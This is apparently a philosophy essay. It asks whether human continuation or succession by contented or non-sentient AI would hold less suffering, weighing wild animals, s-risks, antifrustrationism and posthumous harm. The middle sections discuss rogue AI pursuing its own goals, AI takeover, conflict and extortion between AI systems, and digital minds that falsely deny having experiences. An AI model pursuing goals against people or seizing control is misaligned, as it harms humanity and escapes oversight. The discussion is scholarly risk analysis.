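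AI systems have no use for meat, so animal farming would presumably stop once the last people who wanted meat had died. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) warns that AI systems with flawed human values could expand factory farming, but this is mainly a danger for Continuation, where there are still people to feed. Contented successors might also farm animals if they had bodies like ours, since they wouldn't necessarily care about suffering they never experience themselves.

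Fishing would end too. *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) puts the average catch at 1.1 to 2.2 trillion fish a year between 2000 and 2019. The benefit of ending fishing is less clear, since a fish that isn't caught will eventually die of something else, perhaps hunger or a predator.

Wild animals far outnumber farmed ones. Live Science gives rough figures of 130 billion non-human mammals, up to 428 billion birds and 3.5 trillion fish. The fish figure looks low, since it would mean people catch between a third and two-thirds of all living fish every year. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the soil alone contains about 10¹⁹ arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. That is more than a billion for each living person, and about 95% of these soil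 arthropods are mites and springtails.

Nobody knows whether such small animals feel anything. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls all adult insects "sentience candidates", meaning that the evidence of possible sentience is strong enough for policymakers to take into account. He places spiders, relatives of mites, in a category for animals with weaker evidence that need more study. But even a small capacity for feeling could add up. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) consider the possibility that an insect has a millionth of a person's capacity for pleasure and pain. In that case, 10¹⁹ insects would have the combined capacity of 10 trillion people, more than a thousand times the present human population.

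The effect on wild animals could therefore matter more than the end of farming, and it could either increase or reduce suffering. Tomasik (2016), in *Humanity's Net Impact on Wild-Animal Suffering*, concludes from studies of declining wildlife that human activity over the previous 40 years had, on balance, reduced the numbers of both vertebrates and invertebrates. Wild animals would probably become more numerous if people disappeared and their successors left the land alone, but there would be far fewer if the successors covered it with solar panels and data centres.

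Tomasik, a writer whose main moral concern is reducing suffering, thinks fewer wild animals would be better. In *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering* (2016), he argues that most wild animals have lives with more bad than good. A reply, *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, accepts that wild animals suffer but denies that anyone can show whether the bad outweighs the good, because that would require knowing how many hours of eating grass make up for five minutes of being eaten alive.

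This objection matters for weak negative views, which weigh the animals' pleasure against their pain. A tranquilist doesn't need to know which is greater, because if wild animals feel cravings such as hunger, fewer animals means less craving, even if most live happily. On a lexical-threshold view, we need to know whether being eaten alive crosses the threshold for a deer or a beetle, and nobody has a good way to find out.

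### How successors who feel nothing could create suffering

A non-sentient AI system could try to prevent suffering without knowing what suffering feels like, just as a chess program tries to avoid checkmate without dreading it. The danger comes from capable systems with other goals, which might cause suffering whenever doing so served those goals.

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale. Under the definition David Althaus and Lukas Gloor give in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an event that created 10²⁵ unhappy beings would count even in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. They expect almost any powerful AI system to try to settle space, because most resources are there. If it used even a small part of those resources in ways that involved suffering, the total suffering would be enormous.

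Simulations are one way non-sentient successors could create suffering. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Tomasik imagines an AI system that simulates evolution on a vast number of planets to predict what kinds of aliens it might meet. If the simulated animals were detailed enough to feel, most would die in pain soon after birth. An AI system preparing for war might also simulate many possible battles, with soldiers who can suffer.

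Parts of the successors could suffer as well. Tomasik uses the term "suffering subroutines" for learning processes so similar to our brains' pain systems that they feel pain. The system as a whole might feel nothing while millions of its parts were in distress. Robots that build factories in unfamiliar places might need something like fear to avoid danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an extreme case in which trillions of artificial minds do computational work under terrible conditions.

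Such work may not require sentience. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik considers an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. Setting up factories on many planets would take flexible intelligence, but once they were running, simple machines could do nearly all the work. He quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who points out that people need conscious attention mainly for new tasks. An experienced driver on a familiar road, for example, hardly thinks about driving. A superintelligence that had mastered everything might therefore not need consciousness. Tomasik partly agrees, but he expects some supervisors and scientists to remain. He also expects more sentience if the successors value something complicated, such as a simulated civilisation, because it would have to keep running, while paperclips can simply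 be stored.

Conflict between AI systems is another possible source of suffering, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes it as the main subject of the organisation's research. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that interacting systems pose distinct risks that researchers have neglected, so making each system safe on its own may not be enough. Althaus and Gloor give the example of a ruthless group that threatens to create suffering to extort something from a compassionate one.

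Such a threat works only on someone who cares about suffering, so two AI systems indifferent to it would gain nothing by threatening each other with it. This danger may therefore be greater in Continuation, or wherever compassionate agents hold some of the power. An agenda by Anthony DiGiovanni, listed among the 2026 entries in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, proposes "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that make every party better off, whatever strategies they began with. DiGiovanni considers this an unusually robust way to prevent catastrophic conflict but sees no guarantee that AI systems would adopt it.

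### Would people do better?

Humans might settle space too, and Tomasik puts the chance that this would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. People could send missions to rescue suffering animals on other planets, but nobody has found any such animals, and many people would object to interfering with them. Spreading life from Earth would be easier, and some people regard it as a duty. Tomasik's main reason, however, is that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that captured much more could run many more minds. Total suffering would then probably rise unless suffering became extremely rare.

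He also gives what he calls "made-up estimates" of the suffering that might come from a rogue AI, which pursues its own goals, and from a human-inspired AI, which pursues human goals. The units are arbitrary, and higher numbers mean more suffering.

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suffering subroutines | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
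| Strange or extreme projects | 10 | – |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake, such as violent games | – | 100 |
| Sadism, and wildlife both real and simulated | – | 18 |
| Unforeseen ways to expand the universe | 100 | 70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | −50 |
| **Total** | **210** | **228** |

The totals differ by less than 10%, but this means little because the figures are guesses and, as Tomasik says, the error bars are huge. Without the two rows for unforeseen possibilities, the totals are 110 and 208, and the human-inspired AI looks almost twice as bad. The near tie therefore depends on possibilities that nobody can yet describe. Still, the table shows why one might expect human values to be dangerous, since people are more compassionate than a random AI system would be but also more interested in creating minds like their own.

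In a peaceful handover, people would presumably build the successors to carry on some human projects, so the successors' goals would resemble ours without being identical. Tomasik thinks the risk of a near miss may be greatest in this situation, where an AI's goals are close to human values but no humans are in control to correct mistakes. For example, the successors might try to preserve humanity by simulating it, but leave out some detail to save computing power, which drives the simulated people mad.

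A more hopeful view of Continuation is that people will come to care more about suffering, and that technology will help them act on that concern. In a March 2026 debate, *AGI & Animals*, Erich Grunewald grants that technological progress has so far been largely good for humans and bad for animals. But he thinks people's values have improved, and that technology has hidden the benefit by making factory farming so cheap. He expects later technology to make treating animals well cheaper too. If meat grown without animals cost less than chicken, for instance, animal farming might end without anyone giving up much.

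80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* argues that we should expect future atrocities by default, since past societies committed them all the time and often failed to recognise them. In *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, Stewart worries that a small group could use AI to seize permanent control and intensify factory farming, with no political opposition left to stop it. He is equally worried about an AI takeover, because an AI system that absorbed common human attitudes might preserve nature for its beauty and ignore the animals starving in it.

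Others are less pessimistic. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to an earlier article by Torres, accepts that suffering risks belong in the discussion but finds Torres's bleak picture of human settlement unpersuasive. Althaus and Gloor are concerned about suffering but think it plausible that the future will contain quite a bit more happiness than suffering, though they reject estimates that put the ratio as high as a million to one.

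Another argument for human survival is that people who later discover that spreading through space is a mistake can stop, whereas indifferent machines would have no reason to. Tomasik replies that this assumes people will do the right thing with what they learn, and that most people who found a huge new source of computing power would use it to run more minds. That is a fair point about people in general, but even a few people who object to suffering can bargain with the rest, as Tomasik recommends. They would have less to offer machines that had already taken over.

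Humanity's survival also does not guarantee that compassionate people will be in charge. In one of Tomasik's examples, settling space causes 0.5 units of suffering if human values guide it and 1 unit if they don't. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected amount is 0.75 units, which halves the advantage of human compassion.

The end of factory farming is the best-supported consideration on either side, because we know that the farms exist and roughly how many animals they hold. The possible harms are much larger but rest on speculation about minds nobody has built. How much suffering exists under non-sentient successors will depend mainly on their goals. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that superintelligent AI could either cause such suffering or help prevent it, and this also applies to successors that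 feel nothing.

### The break-even chance

A simple calculation shows how small a risk could reverse the ranking. Suppose there is a chance *p* that the non-sentient successors create 10,000 units of suffering in other beings, and that otherwise they create none. The expected amount is 10,000*p*, which is less than Continuation's 130 units only if

*p* < 130 / 10,000 = 1.3%.

Both numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If a disaster meant a million units, still modest compared with the galactic scales these authors consider, the break-even chance would be 0.013%. Counting farmed animals would raise the break-even chance. If they added 390 units to Continuation, bringing its total to 520, it would be 5.2% with the disaster at its original size.

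Continuation may also lead to disaster. If it has a chance *q* of adding the same 10,000 units, its expected total is 130 + 10,000*q*, and the condition becomes *p* < *q* + 1.3%. For example, if Continuation has a 5% risk, non-sentient successors would cause less expected suffering if their own risk were below 6.3%. So someone who thinks a non-sentient future is dangerous must also judge how dangerous a human one is. If the two risks are about equal, as Tomasik's estimates might suggest, Non-sentient succession has less expected suffering because it avoids the original 130 units. If the successors' risk is three percentage points higher, Continuation has less.

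The three suffering-focused views would each use the calculation differently. For simplicity, suppose again that Continuation has only its original 130 units and no risk of disaster.

A tranquilist can use the 1.3% figure unchanged if the 10,000 units measure craving. Gloor's theory ranks experiences but has no rule for handling risk, so the tranquilist also has to accept that expected amounts are what matter.

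On a weak negative view, human happiness counts in favour of Continuation, so the successors have to be safer. With a weight of *w* on suffering, Non-sentient succession ranks higher only if −10,000*wp* is greater than 1,000 − 130*w*, which means

*p* < 1.3% − 10%/*w*.

| Weight (*w*) | Break-even chance of disaster |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | none: Continuation ranks higher even without any risk |
| 10 | 0.3% |
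| 20 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 1.2% |

Contented successors could run the same terrible simulations, but because they are happy themselves, they can have a slightly higher chance of disaster and still rank above Continuation. At a weight of 10, that chance must be below 0.7%.

On a lexical-threshold view, the break-even chance depends on how many of the disaster's 10,000 units would be extreme. Continuation has 30 extreme units. If all 10,000 were extreme, the break-even chance would be 30 / 10,000, or 0.3%. If the extreme share were the same as in Continuation, it would again be 1.3%. If none were extreme, Non-sentient succession would rank above Continuation even if the disaster were certain.

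These figures are based on the assumption that the future with less expected extreme suffering is better. Extreme suffering is close to inevitable in Continuation, so someone who cares only about the chance that any occurs, however little, would favour the successors unless disaster was nearly certain.

### What if the successors do feel something?

People might also be wrong about whether the successors are sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong stress how little anyone knows about what consciousness is, what it does or how to test for it. Birch would count an AI system as a sentience candidate if it had certain features that leading theories associate with consciousness, such as a global workspace, which makes selected information available to the whole system. But such theories may be wrong, and behaviour is a poor guide to sentience. An animal that weighs a risk against a reward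 may seem to feel something, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that a chess program also weighs the loss of a bishop against a stronger position.

Expert forecasts reflect this uncertainty. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which defines "digital minds" as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent thought it 90% likely that such minds are possible and 73% likely that someone will eventually create one. The median probability that one would exist was 4.5% by 2025, 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. The forecasts also concern whether any digital mind will exist, not how likely a particular kind of successor is to be sentient.

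Asking the successors whether they are sentient may not help. Most respondents expected only a minority of digital minds to systematically and falsely deny having experiences, but even a small share of a huge population could be many minds. If builders discarded every system that claimed to feel something, any sentient systems they kept would be ones that denied feeling anything.

How much this matters depends on how much the successors would suffer if they were sentient. If they suffered as much as future humans, 130 units in total, even a 99% chance of sentience would leave expected suffering slightly lower than under Continuation. With a 20% chance of sentience, they would have to suffer more than 650 units, five times as much as humans, for Non-sentient succession to have more expected suffering than Continuation. They might well be numerous enough to suffer that much. The experts' median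 forecast was that within five years of the first digital mind, such minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

The successors might also be happy. The respondents disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives overall, though they leaned slightly towards yes. Some expected designers to build in wellbeing, while others feared neglect, mistreatment or suffering during training. If successors assumed to be non-sentient turned out to be sentient and mostly happy, the future could be better than expected on a weak negative view, but on tranquilism with Gloor's extension, that mistake can never improve the future.

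## Why does antifrustrationism treat a satisfied preference as no better than none?

Unlike the other three views, antifrustrationism does not count happiness and suffering separately. They matter only insofar as someone wants to feel happiness or avoid suffering. Fehige assumes that the value of a world depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied or frustrated.

That is a large assumption. In the preface to *Preferences*, the collection that includes Fehige's paper, Fehige and Wessels (1998) say they believe that "morality is all about welfare, and welfare all about preferences", and acknowledge that some people regard this view as unsound and old-fashioned. Someone who thinks knowledge or pleasure is good whether or not anyone wants it could still accept antifrustrationism as an account of preferences, but would need further premises to rank whole futures.

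### Frustration without bad feeling

A preference can be frustrated in this sense without causing any bad feeling, as with the woman whose novel is lost after her death. Standard desire theories treat fulfilment the same way. The desired state of affairs has to occur, but the person doesn't have to know about it or feel anything (Heathwood 2015, *Desire-Fulfilment theory*).

Someone can also feel bad about a preference that is satisfied. A runner who wins a race may cry because she believes she came second, even though her preference to win is satisfied. Antifrustrationism accounts for her misery through a different preference, her preference not to feel this way, which is frustrated.

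### The painted tree

Fehige's best-known example concerns a woman called Kate. We paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. Her wish is satisfied as soon as she has it. Fehige asks whether we have done her a favour, and it seems that we haven't. If satisfied preferences were good in themselves, we would have, and we could do her more favours by painting more trees and giving her more pills.

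Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, discusses the example alongside an older one by Derek Parfit. In Parfit's example, someone receives an injection whose only effect is that she wakes each morning with a strong desire for more of the drug, which she can satisfy at once. Parfit thought it implausible that this would benefit her, though Heathwood has criticised the example.

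Both cases support what Dietz calls the reactive view, on which we benefit people only by satisfying desires they already have. The philosopher Brian Barry summed it up as "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". Dietz finds several ideas behind it. One is that the world should fit our desires, whereas our beliefs should fit the world. Giving Kate a wish because the tree is already red therefore looks like cheating, much as it would be cheating to make a false belief true by rearranging the facts. Another is that what is good for someone should suit the person she already is. A desire produced by a pill or hypnosis may be as alien to her as something she could never care about.

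The tree is a weak test, however. Hardly anyone believes that its colour could matter to Kate's life, and the pill tampers with her mind. Either fact might explain why creating and satisfying her desire seems to do her no favour. Dietz also describes introducing a friend to a hobby or a dish that she comes to love. This too creates a desire and satisfies it, and most people would call it a kindness.

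An antifrustrationist can reply that the friend already wanted to enjoy her evenings, and the hobby is just a new way to do that. This is probably true of most people, but the reply is less convincing for someone who cares about hardly anything and does not wish to care more. As Dietz says, such a life seems seriously lacking. Yet antifrustrationism implies that no new passion, however fully satisfied, would make it better in itself.

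### A satisfied, a frustrated and an absent preference

So far we have compared a satisfied wish with no wish. To see where frustration belongs in the ranking, we can give Kate three possible afternoons:

- **None:** she never takes the pill.
- **Satisfied:** she takes the pill and the tree is red.
- **Frustrated:** she takes the pill and the tree stays green.

Satisfied is better than Frustrated, because once Kate has the wish it is better that it comes true. If the painted tree shows that Satisfied and None are equally good, then None is also better than Frustrated. Whatever is worse than one of two equally good things is worse than the other. So the ranking is

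Satisfied = None ≻ Frustrated.

Peter Singer describes this as a ledger in which creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit and satisfying the preference cancels it. The balance can therefore never rise above zero.

Antifrustrationism handles one kind of case very well. Dietz imagines that somebody hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French epic. The hypnosis seems to do her no good, but once she wants the book, buying it for her does seem to benefit her. Antifrustrationism can accept both judgments, since the hypnosis gave her an unsatisfied preference, which it counts as bad for her, and the purchase removes that harm.

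Dietz examines other ways of reaching the same pair of judgments without making every satisfied desire worth zero, and finds that each has a cost:

- We could ignore desires with the wrong sort of cause, such as hypnosis, but then buying her the book would do her no good even after she wants it.
- We could ignore future desires, but then saving money for your old age would not benefit you if you don't yet care about your old age.
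- We could count only the desires people actually have, even when judging what might have happened. If she now wants the book, it follows that she would have benefited from receiving it even if nobody had ever hypnotised her and she had no interest in it.
- We could ignore a desire only from the standpoint of whoever is deciding whether to create it. The same life might then be going well according to one observer and badly according to another.

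The last option would have an odd result for Contented succession. While people were deciding whether to build the successors, the successors' satisfied preferences would count for nothing. Once the successors existed, an observer who could no longer affect their existence would have to count each of those preferences as a benefit, so the two successions would no longer tie.

The argument from Kate's three afternoons also has a weak point. The painted tree suggests that Satisfied is not better than None, but the two may not be equally good either, because they might not be comparable at all. Someone choosing between law and music may find neither career better, and still find neither better after learning that law pays slightly more than she thought. If the careers were equally good, the extra pay would make law better. Satisfied and None may be incomparable in the same way, in which case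 Frustrated could be worse than Satisfied without being worse than None.

*Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities* claims that interests give us reasons to satisfy them but no reasons to create them, which leaves this possibility open. One way to rule it out starts with which options are permissible. If all three afternoons are available, choosing Frustrated is wrong, because Kate would have an unmet wish that we could have met. Choosing either of the others is permissible. If every permissible option is better than every impermissible one, None is better than Frustrated. If we then keep this ranking when Satisfied is no longer available, we arrive at antifrustrationism.

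A critic will object to ranking None above Frustrated. Choosing Frustrated was wrong because we had the paint and did not use it. That reason disappears when nobody could have met the wish, as with many human frustrations, since two people may want the same job or the same spouse. Creating someone who will have one wish that nobody can grant might be neither better nor worse than creating no one. So the case for the ranking depends on treating "no better" as "equally good", which Kate's example does not establish by itself.

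### From one person to whole worlds

Kate exists in all three of her afternoons, and the pill adds one preference to the many she has. Creating a new person adds nothing except extra preferences. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes Fehige's claim that "we don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences". If he is right, we do no good by creating a satisfied person either. On this view, we ought to satisfy the preferences of existing people but have no duty to create new people whose preferences will be satisfied.

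Some of the support for the reactive view is lost in moving from Kate's pill to the creation of new people. Kate's new wish may be alien to her, and implanting it may have violated her autonomy. Neither objection applies to a person who has just come into existence, since she has no earlier outlook for her wishes to clash with and nobody has interfered with her. Dietz observes that the motives behind the reactive view did not seem especially pessimistic about life. Someone could therefore object to giving Kate the pill out of respect for the person she already is, and still think it good to create people who get what they want. To reject that position, Fehige needs the more general explanation that satisfying a preference only ever removes the badness of its being unsatisfied and adds nothing good.

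The title of his paper mentions a Pareto principle. The ordinary version holds that one outcome is better than another if it is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. It normally applies when the same people exist in both outcomes. Extending it to possible people requires a way to compare a person's life with that person's never existing. Under antifrustrationism, only frustrated preferences count, so someone who never exists scores zero, exactly like someone whose preferences are all satisfied.

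In a world inhabited only by Ann and Ben, all of Ann's preferences are satisfied, and all of Ben's are except his wish to be taller. A world with Ann alone is better for Ben, because he has no frustrated preference there, and it is no worse for Ann. It is therefore the better world by the extended Pareto principle. An empty world is as good for Ann as the one where she lives alone. The empty world is therefore as good as a world where every preference is satisfied, and better than any world that contains a frustrated preference.

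Unlike the ranking on a weak negative view, this result doesn't depend on a common scale or a weight. Ann's satisfaction gives her no advantage over never existing, so there is nothing to weigh against Ben's disappointment. The argument does assume that never existing can be better for Ben than existing. Many philosophers find that puzzling, because Ben doesn't exist in the empty world, so nothing there can be better for him. A defender can restate the principle without that assumption by comparing the worlds themselves. Somebody in the first world has an unmet preference, while the empty world contains nobody who has one or who misses what the first world offered.

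We can't use the Pareto principle to compare two populated worlds in which different people have frustrated preferences. We have to add up the frustrations instead, presumably giving more weight to stronger preferences. Suppose one world has a billion people with one frustrated wish each, and another has 1,000 people with 10,000 frustrated wishes each. The first world has a billion frustrations and the second has 10 million, so the second is better, though its inhabitants hardly ever get what they want. Even if we count each of their frustrations fifty times because they mind more, the second world's total is still only half the first's.

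Rival theories have similar difficulties. *Future Generations* (Arrhenius, 2000) points out that the classical moral theories all have perplexing implications about population. Classical utilitarianism, for example, implies that expanding a population could be better even if everyone ended up much worse off. Antifrustrationism avoids that result because it holds that extra people never make a world better, but this also implies that a world with a billion delighted people is no better than a world with nobody.

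### A splendid world with one unmet wish

Of the critiques of antifrustrationism, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers those by Arrhenius, Sven Danielsson, Nils Holtug and Jesper Ryberg the most interesting, though it thinks the view deserves a defence. Dietz mainly objects that the view is radically pessimistic, because it implies that a perfectly satisfied life is no better for someone than never having been born, and that a single unsatisfied desire makes a life worse than never having been born.

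By the same reasoning, an empty world would be better than one in which ten billion people flourish for a million years with every preference satisfied except one man's wish to find his left glove. Fehige and the philosopher David Benatar accept such implications. Knutsson describes his own position as close to theirs and suggests that accepting something like it would settle the main direction of population ethics, leaving mostly questions about what people may do about the size of a population.

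A defender can correctly point out that the splendid world is only very slightly worse than the empty one, because its only debit is a minor frustration over a glove. The defender can also correctly say that the view doesn't imply anyone should destroy the splendid world, since its inhabitants want to go on living and killing them would frustrate far stronger preferences. But this second point doesn't help in a peaceful handover, where nobody dies early. The first doesn't answer the critics, who object that the splendid world is worse at all, and that another trillion splendid lives could not make up for the glove.

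The death of a newborn baby is a harder case. Dietz uses it against the reactive view in general, along with the deaths of a carefree teenager and a heartbroken lover, who may also have no strong desires about the distant future. Saving them seems to benefit them greatly, and the obvious reason is the life they would go on to have. But if satisfying the desires they would form later adds nothing, they lose little by dying.

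The problem is worse under antifrustrationism. Even a good life of eighty years contains many disappointments, while a baby who dies on her second day has had few preferences that could be frustrated. The view therefore implies that the early death is better for her than the good life. An antifrustrationist can reply that the death frustrates her parents' deepest wishes, and that ranking one outcome above another doesn't make it permissible to let a child die. Neither reply explains what the child herself loses, and we seem to have better reason to believe that she loses a great deal than to accept any conclusion drawn from the painted tree example.

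Dietz also doubts that antifrustrationism preserves the appeal of desire theories, which is that your own concerns determine what is good for you. It treats frustration as bad for you whether or not you care about avoiding it, just as hedonism treats pleasure as good for you whether or not you want it. A mountaineer who has failed on nine peaks may be glad to have had all nine ambitions, and if so, she doesn't regard the failures as reasons to wish she had never been born. A defender could count her desire for an ambitious life as another strong preference. But antifrustrationism gives no positive value to satisfying it, so it could never outweigh the nine failures when her life is compared with not existing.

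*Possible preferences and the harm of existence* (Larock 2009) defends a rival view, deprivationalism. According to a summary on antinatalism.info, Larock holds that we can harm someone in two ways, by frustrating a preference she has or by depriving her of a new satisfied one. On this view, the best thing for anyone would be an endless succession of extra satisfied preferences, and death is an infinite harm because it cuts this succession short.

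Larock thus rejects Fehige's claim that a satisfied preference is no better than none, but is no more optimistic about human life. If only those who exist can be deprived of anything, a future full of mortal people could still rank far below an empty one. Immortal contented successors might escape the harm. But it is odd to hold that everyone who dies at ninety after a happy life has suffered an infinite harm. The position also implies that Kate is worse off for every pill she doesn't get, which is roughly the opposite of what the painted tree example was meant to show.

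### Ranking the three futures

In the running example, Non-sentient succession scores zero if we assume that machines that feel nothing have no preferences and leave out living people's wish that humanity survive.

| | Continuation | Contented succession | Non-sentient succession |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frustrated preferences of future beings | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Value | −300 | 0 | 0 |

The two successions tie for first place and Continuation comes last. The Pareto principle alone gives this order, without adding anything up, because nobody in either succession has a complaint to weigh against the 300.

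The ranking depends on satisfied preferences being worth exactly nothing. Suppose future people would also have 3,000 units of satisfied preferences, each worth *v*, where a frustrated unit is worth −1. Continuation then scores 3,000*v* − 300, which is above zero if *v* is more than 0.1. Any value of *v* above zero also breaks the tie between the two successions, as long as the contented successors want something and get it. Our reaction to Kate's pill is hardly precise enough to rule out such a small value. If the pill's benefit to her were a tenth the size of the harm from a frustrated wish, we might easily have judged that it did her no good.

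Tranquilism, with Gloor's extension, ranks the three futures in the same order. But it counts only felt cravings, so it can disagree with antifrustrationism about contented successors whose lives differ slightly from those in the table. Suppose 64 of them enter a knockout chess tournament, all wanting to win, and the 63 who lose congratulate the winner and go home in good spirits. For a tranquilist, nothing has gone wrong, because nobody has felt a craving. An antifrustrationist counts 63 frustrated preferences. If each is one unit, five such tournaments produce 315, enough to put Contented succession below Continuation.

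An experience can also be bad under tranquilism but not under antifrustrationism. Suppose the successors crave their dinner for an hour every day and always get it. Under tranquilism, the whole hour of craving is bad. Whether it is bad under antifrustrationism depends on what exactly they want. If they want to eat at eight o'clock and do, their preference is satisfied. If at seven they already want to be eating, their preference is frustrated until dinner arrives.

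The contented successors therefore need more than freedom from suffering and craving to score zero in the table. All their calm, considered goals must also be fulfilled, including those that conflict with one another and those about events they will never hear about. Their designers might achieve this by giving them only wishes that the world already satisfies, which would be like giving Kate's pill to a whole civilisation. Under antifrustrationism, such a civilisation is exactly as good as a future in which nobody wants anything.

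## Does the wish that humanity survive still count once the people who held it are dead?

Under antifrustrationism, a preference can be frustrated even after the person who held it has died, as when a woman's novel is lost after her death. In a peaceful handover, the wish that humanity survive is frustrated in the same way. Humanity ends only when the last person dies, so nobody who holds the wish will see a world without people.

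The reasoning has three steps:

1. Many people now alive want humanity to continue after their deaths.
2. A preference is frustrated if its object never comes about, even if the person who held it is dead by then.
3. Every frustrated preference makes an outcome worse.

If all three steps are right, both successions, unlike Continuation, frustrate the wish that humanity survive. This frustration counts for 80 units in the running example. Philosophers mostly dispute the second and third steps.

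### Can anything be bad for the dead?

Most people would probably say that nothing can harm someone who is dead, as Heathwood (2025) remarks in *Posthumous Harm*. The main argument against this view starts with Thomas Nagel's example of a living man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, though he never finds out or suffers for it. If this is bad for him, then an event can be bad for someone without affecting their experience, and we can't rule out harm to the dead merely because they experience nothing.

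Antifrustrationists already accept that a frustrated desire is bad even if the person never feels the frustration. The remaining objection to counting the wishes of the dead is a version of Epicurus's point that we never exist at the same time as our death. Suppose Zed wants to be cremated, but the undertaker buries him instead. Zed no longer exists when he is buried, so the burial can't be bad for him then. But if it was bad for him while he was alive, it seems to have had an effect before it happened.

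In the 1970s, Joel Feinberg answered that the harm is done to a dead person's interests. He later withdrew this because it treats each interest as if it were "a little person in its own right", and adopted the view, which George Pitcher also defended, that the harm is done to the person as they were when alive. Heathwood explains why this view doesn't require backward causation with the example of Mia, who smokes a cigarette and announces that it is her last. If she smokes another in five years, today's cigarette was not her last, but the later one doesn't change the past. Similarly, Zed's desire was all along one that would never come true. On this view, if a woman in the last human generation wants humanity to continue, her wish is frustrated for as long as she holds it.

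This answers the problem about time well. Critics can still doubt that such a fact about Zed harms him, and James Stacey Taylor has asked defenders to show that harm can depend on later events with as little difficulty as the truth about Mia's cigarette does. But antifrustrationism may not need to claim that Zed is harmed. Fred Feldman suspected that nothing can harm us once we are gone, yet thought that later events could still be bad for us, which is all we need to rank outcomes.

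Changing desires are a harder problem. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wants to ride a roller coaster on his own fiftieth birthday. If the son has lost interest by then, staying at home seems no loss to him. One explanation is that a wish matters only if the person still has it when it would be fulfilled. The dead no longer wish for anything, so on this account the 80 units no longer count.

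A defender of counting dead people's wishes can reply that the boy wanted the ride only if he would still want it at fifty, whereas nobody wants humanity to survive only if they are still around to want it. But even if the boy had insisted on riding at fifty whether or not he still wanted to, it seems he would lose nothing by missing the ride. A defender can also reply that we can ignore a wish only if the person has changed their mind, which the dead haven't. But we would also ignore the boy's wish if he had lost it through a blow to the head. Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, argues that a solution by David Boonin, a leading defender of posthumous harm, deals with only one of two versions of the problem.

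Whichever rule we choose must also apply to future people. If lapsed wishes count, Continuation gets worse, because nearly everyone abandons childhood ambitions and the 300 units would have to include them. If they don't count, the successions get better. To keep the original figures, an antifrustrationist needs a rule that counts wishes ended by death but ignores wishes ended in other ways, and such a rule is hard to justify.

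### Is humanity's future too remote from anyone's life?

Even when people still hold a wish, its fulfilment may have little effect on how well their lives go. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but they never meet again and Parfit never finds out. It is implausible that the recovery makes Parfit's own life better.

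Parfit suggested that only desires about one's own life should count. Mark Overvold went further and excluded desires for anything that could happen when one no longer exists. Douglas Portmore argues that any plausible desire theory must restrict which desires count, and that these restrictions rule out posthumous harm (Kultgen 2022, *Posthumous Repugnancy*).

The wish that humanity survive seems more like Parfit's wish that the stranger recover than like Zed's wish about his funeral. Most people who hope for humanity's survival will never meet those who would benefit, and the hope isn't about themselves. But a botanist who spends forty years building a seed bank for people in the twenty-fourth century has more at stake than someone who just likes the idea that those people will exist. Heathwood mentions a version of the desire theory that would treat the two differently, because it counts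 only the frustration of a person's aims. Parfit did nothing to cure the stranger, while Zed at least told people what he wanted. If only a quarter of the 80 units belong to people who do something for the long future, this version would lower the figure to 20.

An antifrustrationist could refuse to restrict which preferences count, because Fehige assesses a world by all the preferences in it. But the 300 units would then have to include every future person's disappointed hopes about distant wars or patients they don't know. So counting every preference doesn't clearly help Continuation either.

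### How many people have the wish?

The best-known evidence comes from thought experiments in *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's 2012 lectures. He uses "afterlife" to mean the continued life of other people after one's own death. In the first case, you live out your natural life knowing that a meteor will destroy all human life thirty days after you die (summarised in *After the Meteor Strike*, London Review of Books). In the second, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early, but the whole species has become infertile.

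Scheffler predicts "profound dismay" in both cases, and thinks many of our projects would seem pointless. A review of *Death and the Afterlife* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notes that many people who have given up hope of living forever still find their work and relationships worthwhile, yet Scheffler expects the end of humanity to leave them apathetic and in despair. If he is right, whether we find our lives worthwhile may depend more on the survival of strangers than on our own.

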